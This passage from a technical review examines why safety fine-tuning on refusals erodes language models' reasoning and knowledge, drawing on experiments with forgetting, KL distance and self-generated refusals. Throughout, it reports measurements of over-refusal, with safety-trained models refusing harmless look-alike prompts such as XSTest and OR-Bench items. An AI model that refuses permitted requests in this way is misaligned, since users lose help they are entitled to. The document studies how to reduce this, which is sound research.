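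Refusal-only data has no other examples to keep the model's answers to ordinary prompts from changing. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum post about experiments that train models on very specific data, calls the general problem underspecification. Most of a model's behaviour lies outside a narrow dataset, so the loss doesn't measure changes to it. In the post, models trained on invented facts sometimes mentioned them in barely related situations, but the facts seemed less prominent when the training mix included generic data. Narrow finetuning differs from the post-training of commercial models in degree, since that post-training is probably also much narrower than pretraining.

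### When new answers all push the same way

The worked example has one harmful prompt, but a real dataset has thousands, and their effects on an unrelated prompt can add up or cancel. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out when each happens, using factual recall as the test case. In their smallest model, each fact has an input vector, or key, that stands for the subject of the fact:

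$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for all facts, and $e_i$ is a random vector specific to fact $i$. Here $\alpha$ is the shared part of the inputs and is unrelated to the mixing weight $\alpha$ in the safety objective. A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state $h_i = W_1 k_i$, a normalization step rescales this state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the rescaled state into scores for the possible answers.

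Suppose the model already knows some old facts and now trains only on $n$ new ones. Let $\delta_b$ be the error of new fact $b$, measured at its hidden state. Each new fact changes $W_1$ along its own key, so the state of an old fact $a$ moves by the errors of all the new facts, weighted by how far their keys overlap with its own:

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

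The approximation holds because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. Every old fact's state therefore moves at a rate of $-\alpha$ times the mean error of the new examples, even though the training data contains none of the old facts. The part of the error specific to one new fact affects that fact's own state with a weight of only $1/n$. In the simulations, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $n$ was 128, so the part common to all the new facts had 64 times the weight and the model learned it much sooner.

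The size of the mean error depends on the new answers. Palit and colleagues split a vocabulary of 32 answers into two halves. One set of old facts, A, had answers in the first half, and another, B, had answers in the second. When the new answers all came from the second half, the model at first spread its predictions for the new facts over both halves. Every new fact then pushed probability towards the second half, and the pushes added up. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the pushes largely cancelled out, and the model forgot the old facts only gradually.

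With concentrated answers, recall of set A went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Recall fell quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts. The common push raised the scores of all the second-half answers, so the answers to A lost to them. Most A facts still ranked their correct answer first among the answers in their own half.
- **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts, though it never saw A again.
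- **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly and did not come back. Small pushes specific to each fact kept accumulating and moved each old state towards the answers of the new facts it most resembled.

Normalization produces the recovery. Because it holds the length of each state fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Let $s$ now be the size of the shift and $\sigma$ the size of the individual part. With $d$ dimensions, the shift changes at roughly

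$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

$\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Early on, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once they point to the right answers, the shift interferes with them, and training removes it. Without normalization, the second term disappears and the model never recovers the old facts.

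The same phases appeared in an eight-layer transformer, the architecture language models use, trained on biographies of 4,000 invented people and then on biographies of 500 more. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores removed the collapse but left the slow decline. Larger learning rates deepened the collapse.

In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, whether recall of old facts recovered depended on what the new facts had in common. Palit and colleagues tracked 422 facts that the model knew and trained it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens. When the new facts assigned real employers, cities and languages at random to invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. The kind of product hints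 at the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction remained useful and training did not remove it. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of those old facts, which suggests that the model still stored them.

### From facts to refusals

None of these experiments involved refusals, so applying them to safety training is an inference, though a natural one. Refusals are highly concentrated, since most begin with one of a few phrases. On any prompt that the model was about to answer, the errors therefore all push it towards the same openings. Harmful and harmless prompts also share many features, such as the chat format and the form of a request. If the same mechanism applies, training on refusals should quickly shift the model towards refusing both kinds of prompt, as in the Arabic study, where the model refused almost everything.

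It also suggests that continued training on refusals would not undo the shift. With the random facts about invented people, the model eventually had to learn a separate answer for each fact. With refusals, the shared direction already gives the right answer to every training prompt, so training would push the model less as it learned to refuse but would not reverse the shift. If the shift mainly favours refusal openings, it should leave the order of the other answers mostly intact. Scores based on the probabilities of answer letters would then fall much less than scores on written answers.

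The analogy is weakest where harmful prompts share something that harmless ones lack. A model can learn to refuse in response to the harmful content itself, and then the training changes its answers to ordinary questions less. It can also learn to refuse in response to innocent wording that harmful prompts happen to contain, the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues studied.

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured refusal updates directly. They computed the gradient for each training example, which determines how training on that example changes the weights. They then measured what share of the gradients' total squared size lay in the ten strongest directions. A high share means that the examples change the weights in similar ways. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 200 examples of each kind. The two sets with refusals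 used the same refusals, and the two sets with harmless prompts used the same prompts.

| Prompts and target answers | Share in the top ten directions | Share after subtracting the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Harmless, refused | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Harmless, answered | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals almost doubled the concentration, which supports the inference from facts to refusals. Using harmful prompts raised it further, so shared answers are only part of the cause.

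Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on harmful prompts makes a model more likely to refuse harmless look-alikes. They derived a condition under which a small training step on the harmful examples must raise the probability of refusing a look-alike relative to the probability of answering it. Across three models and five passes over the data, 70% to 84% of the look-alikes met this condition. The predicted changes correlated only moderately (0.24 to 0.37) with the changes after a real step. Chen and colleagues don't treat this link as the sole cause of over-refusal.

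The training data in that study combined 200 refusals with 200 general tasks and 100 look-alikes with helpful answers. Before training, the models on average preferred refusing held-out look-alikes to answering them. After ordinary SFT on the whole set, they preferred answering. A modest number of helpful answers was evidently enough to overcome the tendency to refuse. Halving the refusals' weight in the loss was a less attractive option because, although it increased compliance on most tests of look-alikes, it cut the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench from 96% to 86%.

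### Refusal probability on ordinary prompts

Counting written refusals misses the early stage of the spread, when refusal has become more likely but is not yet the most likely answer. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of refusal while fine-tuning three base models with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. At intervals, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to a fixed list of refusal phrases.

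In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training on normal prompts, such as one asking what happens when a hurricane forms. The model still answered such questions, and its general ability held up. The average refusal probability across 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply. The figure is rough because the list of phrases used to measure refusal includes openings as general as "No,", but the rise is notable in a dataset with twenty helpful answers for every refusal. It fits the worked example, where helpful answers have little effect until refusal has begun to spread.

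Lu and colleagues attribute the spread to the similarity term $K$. They measured its size between groups of 25 harmful, look-alike and ordinary prompts. It was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes throughout training and hardly changed, so SFT did not teach the model to treat the two kinds separately. However, the measure gives only the overall size of one prompt's influence on another, not its sign, so a high value doesn't by itself show that refusal becomes more likely.

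The proposed remedy is to separate the two kinds of prompt before safety training begins. The extra stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes, without training the model on any answers to them. At a middle layer, it pulls together the model's internal states for prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those for different kinds. Later layers stay frozen during this stage. Ordinary safety training then follows on the same 21,000 examples. The table shows results without and with the extra stage, in percent. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and OpenBookQA consists of multiple-choice science questions.

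| Model | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 → 83 | 72 → 81 | 59 → 58 | 41 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 → 71 | 95 → 94 | 71 → 70 | 47 → 44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 → 85 | 93 → 91 | 61 → 59 | 45 → 39 |

The models answered many more of the look-alikes and stayed about as safe or became safer. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 98% of the XSTest look-alikes, up from 73%, but the extra stage had included those prompts. Most of the knowledge scores fell slightly, though Qwen2.5-7B gained eight points on a harder set of science questions. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities of the answer options, so refusals can't explain the lower scores. The extra stage is itself narrow training, and its loss has only a very small term to preserve the model's ordinary predictions.

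After the extra stage, safety training raised the refusal probability on harmful prompts and left it stable on look-alikes and ordinary prompts. The result for look-alikes matches the theory, since their measured similarity to harmful prompts had dropped substantially. The other similarities had changed only slightly, so they don't explain why refusal also stopped spreading to ordinary prompts.

The remedy gave mixed results when Chen and colleagues tried it on older chat models. With the remedy, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 73% of difficult OR-Bench prompts, compared with 66% after plain SFT that included answered look-alikes. But Gemma 7B answered 72% of XSTest look-alikes with the remedy and 81% with plain SFT. The remedy also lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost three points, while plain SFT left it unchanged.

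### Concentrated data and curvature

Similarity between prompts describes the effect of one small step. Over a whole training run, the damage also depends on how sensitive the old abilities are to the particular direction in which the weights move. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a simple approximation. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on pretraining text, $\Delta$ the total change in the weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. After long pretraining the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ is close to zero, so

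$$\mathcal{L}(\theta+\Delta)-\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta \;=\; \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\,\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ is the curvature along the path of fine-tuning. A pretrained model is like a ball at the bottom of a long, narrow valley. It can roll far along the floor without rising much, but a short move up the side raises it a lot. Two fine-tuning runs that change the weights by the same amount can therefore cause very different amounts of forgetting.

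Narrow data seems to steer updates towards the steeper directions. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) computed the updates that different mixtures of mathematics and pretraining text would produce in the pretrained OLMo 2 7B. For each update, they found the smallest step that would increase the loss on pretraining text. Their measure of sharpness is 2 divided by that step size. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the sharpness for pretraining text was about ten times that for other tasks, so only very small steps would avoid increasing the loss on pretraining text. This sharpness fell as the share of pretraining text grew.

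In the same quadratic approximation, the measure equals $\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$ divided by $\Delta^\top g$, where $\Delta$ is now the direction of a single update, which training subtracts from the weights, and $g$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss. A high value can mean that the loss curves sharply in that direction, or only that the update does little to reduce the pretraining loss. Adding pretraining text to the mixture should make the update reduce that loss more, even if the curvature stayed the same.

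Kalra and colleagues then trained the model on a billion tokens, using various data mixtures and learning rates. MMLU scores held up best when the steps were small enough not to raise the pretraining loss, while GSM8K usually gained most from larger steps on mostly mathematical data. The best compromise was about 60% pretraining text, close to the 70% suggested by the sharpness measurements.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on mixtures of fine-tuning examples and pretraining text, varying the proportion of fine-tuning examples (the concentration). It then returned the model to pretraining text and measured how quickly the fine-tuned behaviour disappeared. The loss curvature along the path back rose steadily with concentration, and this curvature could erase the new behaviour even when the two kinds of data did not push the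 weights in opposite directions. This is evidence that concentrated training produces fragile behaviour, but only indirect evidence about the loss of older abilities, because the experiment measured the loss of newly trained behaviour.

Curvature could also explain why, in Mou and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of refusals and general data changed the weights more than training on refusals alone but preserved more ability. The general data may have turned the update towards directions in which changing the weights affects the old abilities less, so a larger change did less damage. Mou and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so this explanation is a conjecture.

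## Training answers the model would not have written itself

A competing explanation is that capability loss comes from the answers in the training data rather than from the tasks missing from it. In most safety datasets, people or another model wrote the answers, and the model being trained might never have produced them. Learning to reproduce them could change how the model usually writes, which could make it worse at mathematics and programming. Short fixed refusals are an extreme case. A reasoning model that normally thinks for hundreds of words would almost never write "I should not answer this question!" and stop thinking, but DirectRefusal trains it to do so a thousand times.

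The update formula partly supports this idea, since less probable answers produce larger errors and so tend to cause larger changes to the model's weights. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, refusals in the model's own words should do little damage, even in a dataset with no ordinary tasks.

### Distance from the original model

The main evidence that distance matters comes from outside safety research. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5 3B three new tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools) either by SFT or by reinforcement learning (RL), using the same prompts. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, filtered for correctness. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

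The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that RL and SFT could each reach. As models improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started from higher scores but had the same trade-off under SFT.

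To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task from pictures of handwritten digits. A small network only had to answer with a digit of the same parity as the one pictured, so any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of a 4. The network first learned to do this and to classify pictures of clothing at the same time, then trained on digits alone. Forgetting was the accuracy it then lost on clothing. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity.

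All these methods can reach perfect accuracy, but they lead to different distributions of answers. When the team plotted forgetting against

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one, the results from every method fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, the figure was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse in the toy task, at 0.34 to 0.58, which agrees with Mou and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight update is a poor guide.

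Shenfeld and colleagues used an "oracle" test to check whether SFT itself caused the forgetting. For each picture, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the digits with the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. If the network had given a picture a 30% chance of being a 4 and a 10% chance of being an 8, the new labels would include three 4s for every 8. These labels are all correct and as close as possible to the network's original predictions. SFT on them caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL.

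Unlike SFT, RL trains a model on its own answers (on-policy data) and lowers the probability of wrong ones. The team tested these two features separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. A preference method that used right and wrong answers the model had not written caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit evidently came from training on the model's own answers.

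None of the new tasks was safety training, and the team could not explain why a larger shift on a new task should damage old abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes how widely the rule applies. It derives a limit on forgetting from the KL divergence on the old task's prompts, and argues that a small divergence on the new task protects the old one only when the two kinds of data are similar enough. Requests for help with fraud have little in common with algebra problems, so the divergence measured on harmful prompts may predict the loss of mathematical ability less well than the toy result suggests.

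### How far a fixed refusal is from the model's own

Let $S$ be the set of all acceptable answers to a prompt and $p(S)$ the original model's chance of giving one. If a new distribution $q$ gives only answers from $S$, its distance from the original model $p$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln p(S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big).$$

The first part is the change needed to always give an acceptable answer. The second is the additional change from choosing among acceptable answers differently from the original model. This second part is zero if the model keeps the original relative probabilities of those answers, as in the oracle test. Lee and colleagues derive the same formula for safety data, with $S$ as the answers a safety filter accepts.

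Before safety training, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 28% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Suppose its chance of a safe response was 28% on every such request. If training made it always respond safely in its own words, its KL divergence from the original model would be $-\ln 0.28 = 1.27$ nats. If training instead made it always give one fixed refusal that originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the divergence would be $-\ln 0.0001 = 9.21$ nats, of which 7.94 come from the wording alone. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and a real reasoning model's chance of such an abrupt refusal may be much lower. The 1.27 is also a low estimate, because the 28% is a share of requests. If the model almost never responds safely to some of them, the average divergence is higher.

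This calculation measures the trained model's distance from the base model, but Shenfeld and colleagues state their rule with the KL in the other direction. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also points out this mismatch. The KL in the other direction is infinite if the trained model never gives an answer that the base model sometimes gave. To avoid this, the next table leaves the trained model a 1% chance of doing something else. In the first row, that is an unsafe answer, and in the second, it is any of the base model's other answers, in their original proportions.

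| What the trained model does 99% of the time | KL(trained ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Responds safely in its own words | 1.21 | 2.73 |
| Gives the fixed sentence | 9.06 | 4.60 |

The fixed sentence is still further away, but by less than twofold instead of more than sevenfold. When distance is measured in the direction the published rule uses, much of it comes from giving up unsafe answers, which any successful safety training has to do. The choice of direction made little difference in the toy task, where the trained-from-base version had an $R^2$ of 0.93, but it could matter more for refusals.

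### Answers from an earlier version of the model

If familiarity were all that mattered, a developer could safely train a model on good answers sampled from it once. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model was trained to follow formatting instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. Forgetting was measured as the average drop in performance on the tasks the model hadn't trained on, including competition mathematics and two safety tests. One kind of SFT used answers from a much larger Llama model, and another, called Self-SFT, used correct answers the model itself had written before training.

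RL again caused very little forgetting. On MMLU, the 8-billion-weight Llama gained 14.6 points from RL and lost nothing elsewhere. With SFT on the larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most runs. Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting. These are the results for two small models, with MMLU as the new task and the KL measured from the base model to the trained one, as in *RL's Razor*.

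| Training | Llama 3.2 1B: points lost elsewhere | Llama 3.2 1B: KL | Qwen2.5 1.5B: points lost elsewhere | Qwen2.5 1.5B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the larger Llama | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Model's own answers, written before training | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| RL | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On both models, Self-SFT produced a smaller KL shift than SFT on outside answers but caused more forgetting. The correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 across the two models and all three tasks. KL separates RL from SFT well here, but it doesn't correctly rank the two kinds of SFT by forgetting.

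When the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass over the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of SFT on outside answers. This may be because answers sampled before training stop being on-policy as soon as the weights change. By the second pass, Self-SFT is training the model on answers from an earlier version of itself. Because the model doesn't have to write new answers at every step, this method can take less compute than full RL.

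Chen, Razin and colleagues also simulated the difference with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model had a separate curve for each, training on its own samples moved the new-task curve to its target and left the old one almost intact. Training on outside samples drew probability away from the old curve. But when the target was far from anything the model already produced, training on its own samples caused forgetting too. Training on its own samples may therefore protect ability less in a model that rarely refuses before training.

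### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to existing safety datasets. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has the model that will undergo safety training reword each example's reasoning and final answer separately. The rewritten answers are still refusals. In one example, DirectRefusal's fixed thought became "For safety, I must not answer this question." DGR keeps the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains comments on the rewriting, such as "here's a rewrite". The model then trains on the new dataset with ordinary SFT.

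In the main test, all parameters of s1.1-7B were fine-tuned on the three sets described earlier: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 with its policy-based reasoning, and R1-ACT with its fixed steps. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. "Safe responses" is an average over three tests of harmful and jailbreak prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Safety set | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Reasoning average | Safe responses | Harmful-response rate, BeaverTails |
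|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
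| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewriting the refusals in the model's own words recovered about three quarters of the reasoning lost to DirectRefusal, while safe responses fell by three points. It recovered more than half of the loss from R1-ACT and a fifth of the loss from STAR-1. The two sets that gained most, DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, have the most stereotyped answers. R1-ACT's refusals, for example, all end their reasoning with the same statement and leave the final answer blank. Even after rewriting, training on each set lowered reasoning by between 9 and 16 points. On the larger s1.1-32B, the average reasoning score was 68.4 before safety training, 47.0 after training on the original DirectRefusal and 60.1 after training on the rewritten version. Safe responses fell from 97.0% with the original to 93.9% with the rewritten version.

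In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues trained on increasingly large samples of the original DirectRefusal, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, as mentioned earlier. In another, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include a model trained on 600 original examples, yet its accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. These figures are probably MATH-500 scores rather than four-test averages, since 66.4% is higher than the model's average before safety training but close to the MATH-500 score of the model trained on the rewritten set.

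Xie and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell with similarity to the original model, and they take this as evidence that distribution shift causes the loss. The experiments that changed the data are better evidence of the cause, because the similarity scores don't measure how unfamiliar the safety data was. The scores compare the trained and original models' answers to MATH-500 problems, using word overlap and similarity of meaning. A model that stops reasoning properly will get more of these problems wrong and write less like the original model, whatever caused the change.

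The scoring method makes the size of the losses somewhat uncertain. The reasoning and the final answer together had to fit within 5,000 tokens, so training could change a score by making answers longer or shorter. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.2% on MATH-500 in this evaluation, whereas Mou and colleagues measured 71.2%. The 4.3% score on MMLU-Pro after training on R1-ACT is below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so missing or unreadable answers must explain part of it. R1-ACT's blank final answers may have taught the model to leave out its final answers.

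### Ten examples

Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal gave the model most of its final safety, and Xie and colleagues got the same result with STAR-1 and R1-ACT. XSTest here measures the share of harmless prompts that the model answers.

| Safety set | Examples | Safe responses | Harmful-response rate, BeaverTails | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 55.1 | 100.0 |
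| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 5.7 | 51.8 |
| | 1,000 | 99.5 | 1.2 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| | 1,000 | 98.4 | 17.1 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 28.8 | 43.8 |
| | 959 | 98.4 | 40.0 | 81.2 |

Models trained on ten examples from STAR-1 or R1-ACT were even safer on BeaverTails than those trained on the full datasets. Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had this knowledge and that training only activated it. Much of that activation was crude, since the ten-example models refused between about half and 70% of the harmless XSTest prompts. If a model can already refuse, it has less need for another writer's refusals, which strengthens the case for training it on refusals it wrote itself.

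In the R1-ACT rows, the ten examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full set has 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The model trained on the full set answered 81% of XSTest prompts, up from 44% with the ten examples, but its reasoning average fell to 21.1. Roughly one harmless example in ten was enough to prevent much of the over-refusal but not to protect reasoning. The harmless answers were few, and they may also have been unfamiliar to the model being trained because a larger DeepSeek model wrote them.

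### Refusals the model writes from scratch

A rewritten refusal still follows another writer's reasoning. Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, a method in which the model writes the whole response. Before each harmful request, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and refusal. The model answers harmless prompts without this instruction. A separate safety model filters the results. Training uses the original prompts, so the finished model has to refuse without being told to.

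The instruction is used because relying on the model to refuse without it works badly. In a comparison without the instruction, the team sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A request with a 28% chance of a safe response would pass about once in 580 tries. The remaining prompts were mostly ones the model already handled well, and training on them didn't make Qwen3-8B any safer.

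ThinkSafe's training text was much more predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than STAR-1's. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. Training on ThinkSafe also preserved reasoning, although using LoRA limited the losses from every dataset. The difference was clearest on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose average accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.6% with ThinkSafe, 64.5% with STAR-1 and 62.9% with DirectRefusal. STAR-1 made that model safer than ThinkSafe did, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

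Swapping training data between models gives stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size each produce a training set by the ThinkSafe method, then trained each model on the other's set. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell 22.6 points to roughly 42%, even though the set included harmless prompts with answers. The DeepSeek model was weaker at reasoning, but copying its mistakes would not alone explain the drop, because its own accuracy was 54%.

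ThinkSafe's answers, like those in Self-SFT, come from the model before training, so they should also become less like what the model would write as training changes it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fully on-policy alternative called OPSA, in which the model writes each response at its current stage of training. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same prompt plus a safety instruction, or an instruction that encourages it to help if the prompt is harmless. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each next token towards the copy's. The table averages results for five Qwen3 and DeepSeek models after full-parameter training. All the training sets drew on the same collection of harmful and harmless prompts.

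| Source of the answers | Average reasoning accuracy | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 68.3 | 54.1 |
| Another model (SafeChain) | 63.8 | 41.3 |
| The model itself, before training (ThinkSafe) | 64.8 | 17.2 |
| The model itself, during training (OPSA) | 67.9 | 12.5 |

Switching from another model's answers to the model's own made it much safer but preserved only one more point of reasoning performance, and reasoning was worse on two of the five models. Switching to on-policy training, which uses fresh answers from the model as it trains, preserved three more points. This agrees with Chen, Razin and colleagues' finding that answers from the initial model are not enough. However, OPSA also changes the loss, and its safety instruction was chosen as the best of thirty candidates, so Fu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of fresh answers. The gain was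 also uneven, at almost nine points on HumanEval and less than one on GSM8K.

### Unfamiliar answers or narrow data

The rewritten DirectRefusal set covered the same narrow range of tasks as the original. It used the same thousand harmful requests, still taught the model to refuse all of them, and contained no mathematics problems or ordinary questions. Reasoning recovered by 30 points anyway, so the lack of general data can't by itself explain most of the original loss. The R1-ACT result supports this, because that set included harmless tasks and reasoning still collapsed.

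But the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the cause, because rewriting also replaced a thousand copies of one thought with many differently worded ones. By the mechanism that Palit and colleagues described, varied answers should partly cancel each other's effects on unrelated prompts, whoever wrote them. Rewriting sometimes changed the content too. One refusal to a question about selling marijuana online originally ended with general advice to sell legal products, and the new version suggested e-books, courses and software. It would help to separate familiarity from variety if one copy of a model were trained on a thousand repetitions of its own most likely refusal, and another on a thousand varied refusals by a different model.

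Mou and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the rival explanation. GPT-4 wrote their OpenOrca answers, yet adding these to the refusals usually preserved ability. If answers from another model were harmful in themselves, the mixture should have done more damage than the refusals alone. A chat model may assign a higher probability to ordinary helpful answers than to refusals of requests it would otherwise have fulfilled, but the OpenOrca answers still came from another model.

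The two explanations describe different parts of the same update. Training on a fixed, unfamiliar refusal causes a large change in the same direction every time. Rewriting the refusal can make each change smaller and more varied. General data corrects the changes when they affect how the model answers ordinary prompts.

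## Whether the lost ability is erased or only withheld

Neither explanation settles whether a model that scores lower has lost the ability or still has it but no longer uses it.

### Scores below chance

Forgetting alone can't push an MMLU score below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't explain the 9.34% and 6.25% that Llama and Mistral scored in Mou and colleagues' experiments after SFT on refusals alone. Most of the models' replies can't have begun with a letter the grader could read. If a model gives a readable letter on a share $r$ of the questions and guesses on those, it scores $r/4$. Llama would then have given readable answers to 37% of the questions, and Mistral to only 25%. If the models did better than chance on the readable answers, those shares would be smaller. A model could also score below chance by consistently choosing wrong letters, but doing that across 14,000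 questions would require a good deal of knowledge.

The unreadable replies give no information about knowledge in either direction. This matters for any formula that corrects for guessing. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions that a model truly knows from its accuracy $a$ on a test with $k$ options:

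$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

The formula assumes that the model picks an option at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. For Llama, it gives 39% before safety training and an impossible −21% afterwards, because the model no longer picks an option every time. Harmon and colleagues replace negative values with zero. For a model that mostly refuses, that would treat missing answers as evidence that it had forgotten everything.

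The coding scores suggest that the ability is withheld. HumanEval scores hardly fell in the same SFT models, and passing its tests requires understanding a description in English and writing a working function. Perhaps the training made these models refuse exam questions, or answer them in the wrong form, but had little effect on how they handled requests for code. This is only an inference, because a model could lose its knowledge of law without getting worse at short Python functions. SFT on refusals alone also harmed ordinary conversation, lowering Llama's MT-Bench score from 7.43 to 6.06 and Mistral's from 6.55 to 3.08. In one of Mou and colleagues' examples, Llama after DPO did not refuse a harmless multiple-choice question, but gave a wrong answer and ignored the required format.

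### Recovery after brief retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model still stores answers it can no longer give. They divide task performance into knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task. To separate the two, they trained a model from scratch on facts about invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer.

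The model first learned statements about 100,000 people and then learned to answer questions about them. When it next trained on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

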